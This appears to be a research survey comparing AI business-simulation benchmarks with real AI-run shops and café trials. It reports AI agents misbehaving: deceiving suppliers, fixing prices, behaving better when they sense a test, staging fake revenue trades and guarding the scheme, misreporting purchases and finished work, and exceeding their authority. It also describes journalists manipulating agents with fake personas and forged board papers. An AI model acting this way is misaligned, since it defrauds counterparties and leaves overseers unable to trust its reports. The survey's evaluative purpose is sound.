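The strongest evidence for the objection is the comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, but showed none of Opus 4.7's other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also earned much less. But honesty doesn't make an agent pay scammers or leave its machine empty. It might have made Opus 4.8 a weaker negotiator, since Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing a rival quote can help in bargaining. The comparison can't show how much of that difference came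 from bluffing, because the two models differ in many other ways. A better test would run the same model with and without an instruction never to make false claims to suppliers.

The instructions also encourage some of this behaviour. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the agent was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". A model that lies under this instruction might not lie for an employer who asked it to run the business honestly. This matters little for judging coherence, because the agent still has to keep its scheme going, but it matters much more for predicting how the model would treat real suppliers.

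### Whether the agents know it is a simulation

Recent models often do know. Opus 4.6 worked it out in early 2026, according to Manthorpe, and Andon Labs says Opus 4.8 was often aware of it too. In the November results, Claude Fable 5.2 even recalled the research paper about the benchmark, including that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales.

This knowledge can make an agent behave better or worse. Opus 4.8 joined one price agreement after reasoning that the simulation allowed it, but turned down another because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks it declined more to avoid a penalty than for ethical reasons. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude, citing ethics and integrity. An agent may therefore behave honestly in a run only because it expects to be checked.

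The effect can be large, as an experiment outside the simulated shop shows. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take an illegitimate shortcut, and in some runs began the prompt with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a simulated business. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a newer model behaves well in a test for the same reasons as an older one.

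Anthropic's own measurements suggest that evaluation awareness is becoming more common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators examined the internal workings of its models during audits and found signs of a model treating the situation as a test, and acting on that, in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how this changes the model's behaviour, which one would need to know to correct a test result for it.

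Knowing about the test does not seem to have helped Fable 5.2 make money. It finished twelfth with $9,628. 新智元 relays Andon Labs' account that the agent took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customer complaints for exam questions, and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs does program suppliers to cheat and go bankrupt. But a bankrupt supplier delivers nothing, so the right response is to find another one whether or not the bankruptcy was planned.

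Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to this caution. Fable 5.2 also negotiated poorly, paying 40% more for the same goods, and had a poor memory. So knowing it is in a test can distort a model's Vending-Bench score, but there is no sign yet that it lets the model fake coherence. To earn a good balance, the model still has to reorder stock, keep track of suppliers and follow its plan for thousands of messages.

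Andon Labs regards simulation awareness as a limitation of purely simulated tests. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, the company responds by making "digital clones" of its real deployments. Each clone copies a real business environment and continues it as a simulation that Andon Labs can run repeatedly.

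## Simulated startups, online shops and supply chains

A low balance in Vending-Bench 2 can come from bad memory, weak bargaining or the agent's suspicion that it is being tested, and the score alone doesn't show which. In 2026, several research groups built business simulations that focus more on particular parts of the job. Five of them cover a startup, a software company, two online shops and a coffee supply chain. Unlike the original Vending-Bench, all five include a baseline strategy that doesn't use a language model.

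### Cheating clients in YC-Bench

YC-Bench (He et al.) gives an agent one year to earn as much as possible with a startup that has $200,000 and eight employees it can't replace. Each turn, the agent picks contracts from a market, assigns employees to them and moves the clock to the next event. Repeated work for one client builds trust, which cuts the work on later contracts by up to half. But every completed contract raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it, so the payroll keeps growing.

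About a third of the clients cheat. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts, the simulation at least triples the amount of work. Suppose a contract lists 800 units of work with a seven-day deadline, and the whole staff can do 300 units a day. The job should take less than three days. If the client cheats, the job grows to 2,400 units and takes eight days. The agent misses the deadline, earns nothing and pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward.

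The harness keeps only the last 20 turns, so the agent soon loses access to this episode, while the same client keeps offering well-paid contracts. Whether the agent accepts them depends largely on its notes. A note that a contract failed in March helps little, because the agent might have failed for another reason, such as assigning too few people. A useful note includes the client's name, the fact that the workload grew after acceptance, and an instruction not to work for that client again. The three best models wrote notes like this and accepted cheating clients' contracts about a quarter as often as the next best model. In two-thirds of all runs, the notes contained no blacklist.

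Memory is only one factor here. The agent can look up its successes and failures with every client at any time, and its instructions warn that some clients are unreliable. So even without useful notes, it could avoid most of the damage by checking a client's record before accepting a contract.

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, averaged $1.21 million. GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. The models date from early 2026, and newer versions have since replaced the leaders.

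On turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether the staff could finish a contract in time, and a rule to take one task at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. It averaged about seven open tasks at once and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. The instructions may be partly to blame, because they told every agent to run several tasks at once when possible, which contradicts Sonnet's rule, but they gave it no reason to ignore the formula.

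Gemini 3 Flash did better with almost no planning. Every turn it accepted a task, assigned all eight employees, started the work and advanced the clock. This strategy resembles that of the baseline program, which always takes the best-paid contract and assigns everyone to it. Flash accepted 12 contracts from cheating clients and failed them all, yet it never went bankrupt and averaged $394,000, the fifth-best result. A profit in YC-Bench is therefore weak evidence of careful long-term planning, at least below the top three.

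He and colleagues also varied how many turns of history four of the models kept, from 20 to 50. Three did best with 30 turns and GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and all four got worse with longer histories. With 30 turns, GPT-5.4 issued fewer commands per turn and never learned to combine the steps for starting a task. If forgetting were the main problem, a longer history should have helped more.

### A software company run through code

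*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a simulated subscription-software company for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left at the end. It works mainly by writing Python. It can call 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and funding research, and it can query a database with 19 tables. It never sees how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to estimate both from cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network.

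At the start of each simulated week, about 70 times in a full run, the harness clears the agent's history and leaves only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. The database still holds the company's records, so the file matters most for what the database doesn't contain, such as the agent's plan and the reasons behind its earlier decisions.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. On that generous measure, three models ended with more than their starting cash. Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. None of the 16 beat the baseline, which made $15.8 million. The baseline is a program that keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts its server capacity to recent use.

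The baseline had an advantage, because Chen and colleagues searched over many versions of the program and reported the best one, while each agent had to learn the market during its run. A simple program chosen without that search might not beat the agents. Still, the comparison shows that a steady policy works well in this market, and that the agents found nothing better even though they could change everything every week. The 16 models date from mid-2026 or earlier and don't include GPT-6 Astra.

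The ranking by best run can hide a model's failures. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, which used the same random seed. If a bankrupt run counts as zero, its average is about $3.8 million. Across all models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy.

Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 each survived all three of their runs, but the best of those runs ended with $365,346, almost two-thirds less than the starting cash. According to its memos, Claude Opus 4.7 grew cautious early and repeatedly chose to spend less and wait. Fable 5 was still revising its plan near the end. It also spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors in the simulation copy more slowly than general ones.

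Chen and colleagues shortened the run to 50 days to test whether its length was the problem. No model finished with more cash than it started with, and the researchers conclude that models are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. Another possible explanation is that a company that starts without customers needs more than 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding them.

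The harness also made a large difference. Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex, the coding harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. In both, the agents took far fewer turns per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that these products' software engineering instructions caused this.

### Refunds that arrive late

Spending in CEO-Bench can take weeks to pay off, and it is hard to trace a particular sale to a particular decision. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates individual orders, which makes the delay easier to follow. The agent runs an online shop for 365 days and chooses from 98,843 real products on 1688, Alibaba's Chinese wholesale site. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, can list up to 50 products, and gets a turn every 12 simulated hours.

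The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop immediately buys it from a supplier, who ships it. The shop therefore pays the supplier before it can use the customer's payment, which becomes available up to a week after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews can also take up to a week after delivery to appear. With ordinary shipping times, the agent may not learn that a product is bad until 12 days, or 24 turns, after the first order. If the product looked like a success in the meantime, dozens more orders may already be on their way. The agent must then connect the complaints with a listing it created weeks earlier and decide whether to remove it.

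An old decision can also hurt the rest of the shop through its rating. The rating is a weighted average that begins as if the shop already had 20 orders with a score of 4.0. A bad review has a score of 1.0 and counts twice. One bad review in a new shop therefore gives

(20 × 4.0 + 2 × 1.0) / 22 = 3.73.

When the shop's rating is below 3.8, demand for every product falls by 20%. Three normal orders, which score 4.5 each, would lift the rating back above the threshold. After an early bad review lowered its rating by a star in one run, Qwen3.7-Max changed the prices of 40 listings, which may have been far more than it needed to do.

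Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two agent frameworks, ReAct and Hermes, running each pairing three times. ReAct is a minimal loop that gives the model only the shop's tools. When the history reaches 160,000 tokens, the harness reminds the model to save what matters in a memory document, then cuts the history to the latest 30,000 tokens. Hermes, from Nous Research, replaces old history with summaries and adds tools for planning, running code and saving written procedures.

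Average final assets were 53% higher with Hermes than with ReAct. Seven of the eight models did better with Hermes, with gains from 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 188% for Qwen3.7-Max, while Kimi K2.6 did slightly worse. The choice of model mattered more than the framework. The best model ended with six times as much as the worst with ReAct, and 3.6 times as much with Hermes. About 62% of the variation among the 16 average scores comes from the model, 21% from the framework and the rest from how particular models and frameworks combined.

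The winner depended on the framework. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with ReAct, at 40,890 yuan, while Qwen3.7-Max came first with Hermes, at 59,460 yuan to Sol's 52,930. But Qwen's lead may be luck, because its three Hermes runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean.

Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,610 yuan, more than three times the best agent's result. A simple program that refilled empty slots from the daily market report made 24,480 yuan, and ten of the 16 pairings beat it. The people's rating was no better than the agents', and about one in eight of their orders went wrong, which is typical of the agents too. But the people sold far more and kept changing their products to suit the season. They stayed active all year, while some agents acted in barely a tenth of their turns during their quietest month.

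Several agents recorded a mistake as fact and acted on it for a long time, even though their memory tools worked. In one run, Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the remaining ones. In this simulation, demand for each product is independent, so removing a listing only loses its sales. The agent cut its shop from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. In another run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots. It noticed the error only after day 285.

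### One roaster and five fixed firms

Nobody in MerchantBench bargains with the agent or plans against it. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee economy in which language models run all six firms: two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model runs Roaster A for 90 days and tries to maximise its profit. It can take at most 20 actions a day, such as making an offer, sending a message or roasting beans. Green beans keep for 60 days and roasted beans for 21, so a roaster that buys too much loses money.

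Agents have much more memory than in the startup simulation. Each agent keeps its full history until that history nears one million tokens, then summarises it and continues from the summary. It can also save notes and programs in its own workspace.

Sugiura and colleagues change only the model in charge of Roaster A between main runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms in all of them, so no model can earn more just because it faced weaker rivals. In shorter runs of 30 days, the researchers replaced Sonnet in those five firms with a weaker model, Qwen3.8-Flash. GPT-6 Astra's profit rose from about $3,000 to $7,400, and Sonnet's rose from $4,300 to $7,900. A CoffeeBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model ran the other firms. But the five models tested this way finished in the same order against both sets of rivals, which suggests that Sonnet's lead doesn't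 depend on trading with itself.

The models' ranking depends more on the role. When the same five models ran a farm or a shop instead, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best farmer and Astra the best retailer. Results still vary from run to run even though the model behind the other five firms is fixed, because those agents respond to offers and compete with each other.

| Roaster A | Average profit over 90 days | Gross margin |
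|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% |
| Simple trading program | $3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

Each figure is an average of three runs, which is enough to separate the top two from the rest but not to settle the smaller gaps. The simple program's profit had a standard deviation of $3,475, so Kimi's lead over it may be due to chance.

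Most of the gap comes from prices. Opus 5.5 earned slightly more revenue from coffee than Sonnet 5.5 but kept less than half as much of each dollar. Sonnet offered farmers an average of 15% less than they asked and paid about $4 a kilogram, while the other models paid $5 to $7. The two farmers together earned only $3,100 in its runs, and the whole economy earned less than it did with Astra as Roaster A. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's lead was largely a transfer from its suppliers. As in Vending-Bench 2, such bargaining mostly reflects commercial skill rather than coherence.

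In separate 30-day runs, Sugiura and colleagues told the agents running both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue or be replaced. Astra proposed that the roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, although neither would gain anything. When Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro ran the other roaster, the trades took place in all three runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed in two of three, and Sonnet 5.5 always refused.

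In the vending simulation, Andon Labs had found that Astra never lied. That is compatible with the coffee result, since Astra described those trades openly to its partner. But the two results show that a good record in one simulation may not carry over to another with a stronger incentive. The instructions also stated that only revenue counted and left the method to the agent. The inflated trades stopped when Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud.

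Some of this misconduct was quite coherent. In a version with a profit target, two Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000 on day 7. Each booked its sale as profit and kept the coffee it had bought on its books at $12,000 until it was used or sold. A week later, one of them was still protecting the scheme. It turned down real orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up that coffee.

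### What the shop could have earned

A profit of $15,000 is hard to judge without knowing how much profit was possible in the market. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) try to measure this separately in *Business Arena*. Their agent starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in other countries, competing with 60 scripted sellers. The run lasts only 30 simulated days, but those days include a year's festivals, and strong agents make thousands of tool calls. The agent works continuously and keeps its own notes, files and programs.

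To estimate how much money could be made, experts wrote fixed strategies that use only information the agents can see. The best one estimates demand, updates the estimates from sales, and uses them to set prices, advertising and orders. It finished with $436,195 in the same market the agents faced. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged $188,488 over ten runs. Its gain over the starting money was about 30% of the expert strategy's.

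The expert result is a lower bound on the profit available, and a better strategy might earn more. The people who wrote the expert strategy already understood the simulation, while the agents were new to it. As in CEO-Bench, that prior knowledge may explain part of the gap.

Pan and colleagues trace each gain or loss back through the records to the decisions behind it to see which opportunities an agent took. When a tariff rose in one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new rate, paused sales to the United States and resumed them with the buyer paying the tariff. The order that followed earned $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 set one price for all countries, left out shipping and tariffs, and lost $34 on the matching order.

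This method also distinguishes between ways of missing an opportunity, which final net worth alone would not do. Qwen 3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 both had poor results, but for different reasons. Qwen 3.7 Max spent only 22% of its starting capital, leaving most of its money unused. MiniMax M3 spent 61%, but on goods that sold slowly.

A trace of this kind doesn't prove that a different decision would have turned out better, because the market might have changed anyway. To test this, Pan and colleagues built a way to save the whole state of a run, including the agent's files and context, and continue it several times with different actions. Because the continuations share the same past, a consistent difference in profit comes from what the agent did next.

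The most telling failure is that some agents keep incurring fines that appear repeatedly in their own accounts. Agents need permits to sell certain products in certain countries, and the fine for selling without one rises with each offence, from at least $500 for the first to at least $2,500 from the fifth on. MiniMax M2.5 committed nearly 23 offences in an average run and paid $51,750 in fines, almost 90% of what it lost. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid none. To avoid the fines, an agent has to find the rule once, apply early for a permit and wait for approval.

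Of the 150 runs, 51% lost money. With ten runs per model, though, these averages are more reliable than those of the other four benchmarks. When Pan and colleagues split the runs in half, the models ranked in much the same order in both halves.

### What each design isolates

YC-Bench comes closest to isolating the effect of memory, because He and colleagues varied how much history an agent kept without changing the simulated business. But a longer history also changed how many commands the agents issued, so the result doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of issuing more or fewer commands. A direct test of note-taking would run the same model with and without its notes.

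CEO-Bench offers better evidence on adaptation. Its competitor keeps raising what customers expect, partly in response to the agent's improvements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, so a good part of the difficulty, at least for that model, comes from having to keep improving.

Delayed feedback is central to MerchantBench, but the gap between agents and people also reflects seasonal demand, limited cash and the work of finding products. Running the same shop with immediate refunds would show how much the delay matters. CoffeeBench isolates the effect of other traders most clearly, because Sugiura and colleagues can replace them without changing anything else. The sellers in Business Arena follow scripts, so they change their prices but can't join a scheme.

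None of the five simulations isolates the effect of run length. CoffeeBench offers some evidence, because five models ran the roaster for both 30 and 90 days. The same three models came top in the same order at both lengths, so 30 days was enough to identify the best traders. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have got worse with time. It made $1,122 on average in 30 days but lost money over 90, although its runs varied too much to be sure.

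### Where the rankings agree

Six models appear in CEO-Bench, MerchantBench and Business Arena. They rank as follows against one another, based on the best run for CEO-Bench, the average of both frameworks for MerchantBench and the average of ten runs for Business Arena.

| Model | CEO-Bench | MerchantBench | Business Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
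| Qwen 3.7 Max | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The same models rank strongest and weakest across the simulations, despite different markets, tools and memory rules. That suggests the simulations measure some general ability in common, though it could be skill with tools and numbers as much as coherence. The middle rankings are less stable. In MerchantBench, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are almost tied, and Qwen's second place depends on the Hermes runs, which varied widely.

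Gemini 3.1 Pro's results conflict the most. It came first in Business Arena but went bankrupt in two of its three YC-Bench runs. In YC-Bench it wrote no notes, a serious handicap when the model can see only a short history. In Business Arena it wrote a program that calculated a price for each country and blocked sales below a minimum margin. Such a program keeps applying a rule even when the rule is no longer in the model's context. This may explain the difference, although three runs is a small sample.

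The CEO-Bench results also conflict with those of Vending-Bench 2, where Claude Opus 4.7 earned much more than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 came first and Opus 4.8 third, while the best run of Opus 4.7 ended with only $70,620. One likely reason is that agents make money differently in the two benchmarks. Vending agents depend on haggling with suppliers played by a language model, and Opus 4.8 lost heavily to dishonest ones. Chen and colleagues used formulas for almost all outcomes so that an agent couldn't win by making promises to gullible simulated suppliers. Their simulation gives more weight to analysing data and forecasting cash, which a model can do well even if it haggles poorly.

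## Real shops run by AI agents as a check on the simulations

If the simulations are good tests, agents that do well in them should also do well in real shops. Since early 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic have put agents in charge of several real businesses. Many of the memory mistakes these agents made had already appeared in the simulations. But the simulations have been a poor guide to profits, partly because real customers and employees do things that the simulations left out.

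### The office shop, spring 2025

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first test, a follow-up to Vending-Bench. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and talked to customers on Slack.

The shop had real customers, but its dealings with suppliers were still simulated. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

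Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused to sell harmful ones, but it lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. Selling cubes for less than it had paid caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

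Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, according to one of them. On an item that costs $2 and sells for $3, that discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When the employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

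On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee told it that no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver products in person, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

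Claudius recovered after noticing that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where security told it that someone had made it believe it was human as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash had recovered in the 2025 simulation by noticing when an email arrived. Claudius's recovery is less reassuring because the agent replaced one false belief with another.

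### New tools and a chief executive

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave it a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. A person still had to approve purchases. A second agent took over custom merchandise, and a third, "Seymour Cash", supervised Claudius as chief executive.

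Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic admitted that it could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Seymour, the agent acting as chief executive, probably didn't help. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

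Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even with the same agent. Because the model, the tools and the customers' behavior all changed at once, the better results can't show that a higher simulated score leads to a more profitable shop.

### Seventy journalists

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the same system. Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, describes three weeks that ended in bankruptcy. The first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one of them used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another cited a fake company rule, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them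 all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. The new version held out for a while, until the reporter behind the Soviet story produced forged board papers that suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. The agents discussed the papers and accepted them, and everything was free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window had filled up, which made it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals. That might explain why the 140-message campaign worked, but it explains the forgery less well, because even an agent with perfect memory would have needed to ask someone outside the chat whether the board was real. The trial also can't show how much harder Sonnet 4.5 was to fool, because the reporters already had a week's practice.

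A newer agent resisted one similar trick. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs. Vendo rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel letterhead. This result is encouraging, but one forged letter is a much weaker test than three weeks in a newsroom.

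### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave its agent, Luna, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors, chose the stock and hired two shop assistants at $22 to $24 an hour.

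Luna failed to assign staff for opening day, as SFist (2026) reported, and later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. It also kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop.

The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg covered it, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Pesante's *Usa, il primo negozio totalmente gestito dall'Ia è in perdita* gives the same figure about a month and a half after the opening. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If both assistants work 40 hours a week, wages of about $263 a day and rent of about $247 add up to $510. Luna's estimate is therefore roughly right only if the $500 is what is left after paying for the goods.

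Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders told reporters this was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGATE report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

Luna is not to blame for all of the loss, because Andon Labs committed the shop to a rent more than 100 times the simulated machine's daily fee.

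### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with human baristas and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Its budget was about $21,000, according to Kotaku, citing the Associated Press. By May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona had therefore spent more than $16,000 within weeks, though some of that probably went on one-off opening costs.

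PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists several wasteful purchases by Mona, the AI running the café. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. It also bought 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to avoid the problem of fresh ones spoiling.

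The ten orders look like a failure of coherence, because each one made sense only if Mona ignored the others. The eggs and tomatoes look like a different kind of failure, because Mona could have remembered every order and still not understood what a café can do with an egg.

### Mistakes the simulations had shown

In the startup simulation YC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a sensible rule and broke it on the next turn. Luna, which runs on the same model, did something similar with its staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. According to Goryachev, Luna recommended dismissal only after an Andon Labs employee asked it to search its memory for its guidelines and reconsider whether the worker was right for the job. The policy was still in Luna's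 external memory, but Luna hadn't looked it up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same problem in the first vending simulation, where it never retrieved its daily summaries.

Vendo, the purchasing agent at Fortune, wrote in its notes that it had bought items when it hadn't. It discovered the mistake late and ordered everything the night before the conference. Agents in *Push Your Agent* also claimed to have finished incomplete work.

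The closest thing to a direct comparison involves Claude Sonnet 4. Petersson said that this model had no breakdowns in the vending simulation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the same model acting as chief executive of a real vending business. When slow replies from staff delayed refunds, it wrote pages of text about a "nuclear payment apocalypse". Treating a small delay as a catastrophe was already a known failure, but nothing in the simulation had suggested that this model would do it.

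One likely reason is that the simulated shop had only one manager. Andon Labs observed that the agents' language escalated most when they talked to each other.

### Problems the simulations left out

Real shops expose the agent to a room full of colleagues trying to outwit it, which neither vending simulation does. Andon Labs describes a real "happy hour" in which Claude Sonnet 4 offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered 1,000 of these credits, then persuaded the agent to let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit, which left him with about $49,000 of free credit. Other customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced the agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. They never received the laptops because a person had to approve the purchase. By August 2025, seven real machines had brought in more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents had made a meaningful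 profit.

Simulated shopkeepers mostly lied to suppliers to make money, while nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found on the real machines involved agents making things up to please a customer. GPT-5, for example, repeatedly insisted that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts. Many of the models that lied in the simulations are newer, so the difference may come from their training rather than from the setting.

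Employing people creates problems that hardly exist in the simulations. The eight workers in YC-Bench are never late and have no days off, whereas one of Mona's deliveries arrived at 5 a.m. and a barista had to come in on his day off. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius offered a staff member $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was well below California's minimum.

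Petersson thought that a human boss would have dismissed the tardy employee much sooner. Luna may have been patient on purpose at first, since *On Running a Real Business*, an early post in its name, promised to work with an employee before considering dismissal. But the shops don't yet test whether an agent can take responsibility for employees, because Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and its people reviewed and carried out the dismissal.

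### How far the shops can test the simulations

Andon Labs staff made the agents look better than they are by stopping some of the worst decisions before they cost anything. Customers often made the agents look worse, because some spent hours trying to make the manager fail, which few ordinary shops face. Each business is also a single case with no human-run shop for comparison, so nobody knows whether a person could make a profit on Union Street at that rent.

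The models also kept changing. Andon Labs had used six models on its seven machines by August 2025, but it did not report profits for each model, so outsiders can't check whether the model that did best in the simulation also did best in the real shops.

The strongest claim for progress comes from Petersson, who told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the agent at Anthropic's vending machine, though cafés and shops were messier. This would fit the rising scores in simulations, but he gave no figures and has an interest in the answer. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the site of its investor Y Combinator, describes the business as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing. Anthropic sells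 the model behind Claudius. Both companies have published embarrassing failures, which makes their accounts more credible, but stories such as an AI ordering eggs without a stove are also good publicity.

Andon Labs could run a more direct test with the "digital clones" it makes of its real businesses. It could let a clone run for a simulated month, then compare the predicted sales, losses and mistakes with what happened in the shop.

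## Cicero: a Diplomacy system built around a planner

The business simulations mainly test whether an agent can keep track of its own affairs. In the board game Diplomacy, an agent must also keep track of what it has told six rivals and what they have told it. Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to reach human-level play in the full game, which includes free conversation between players, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022).

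### The rules that matter

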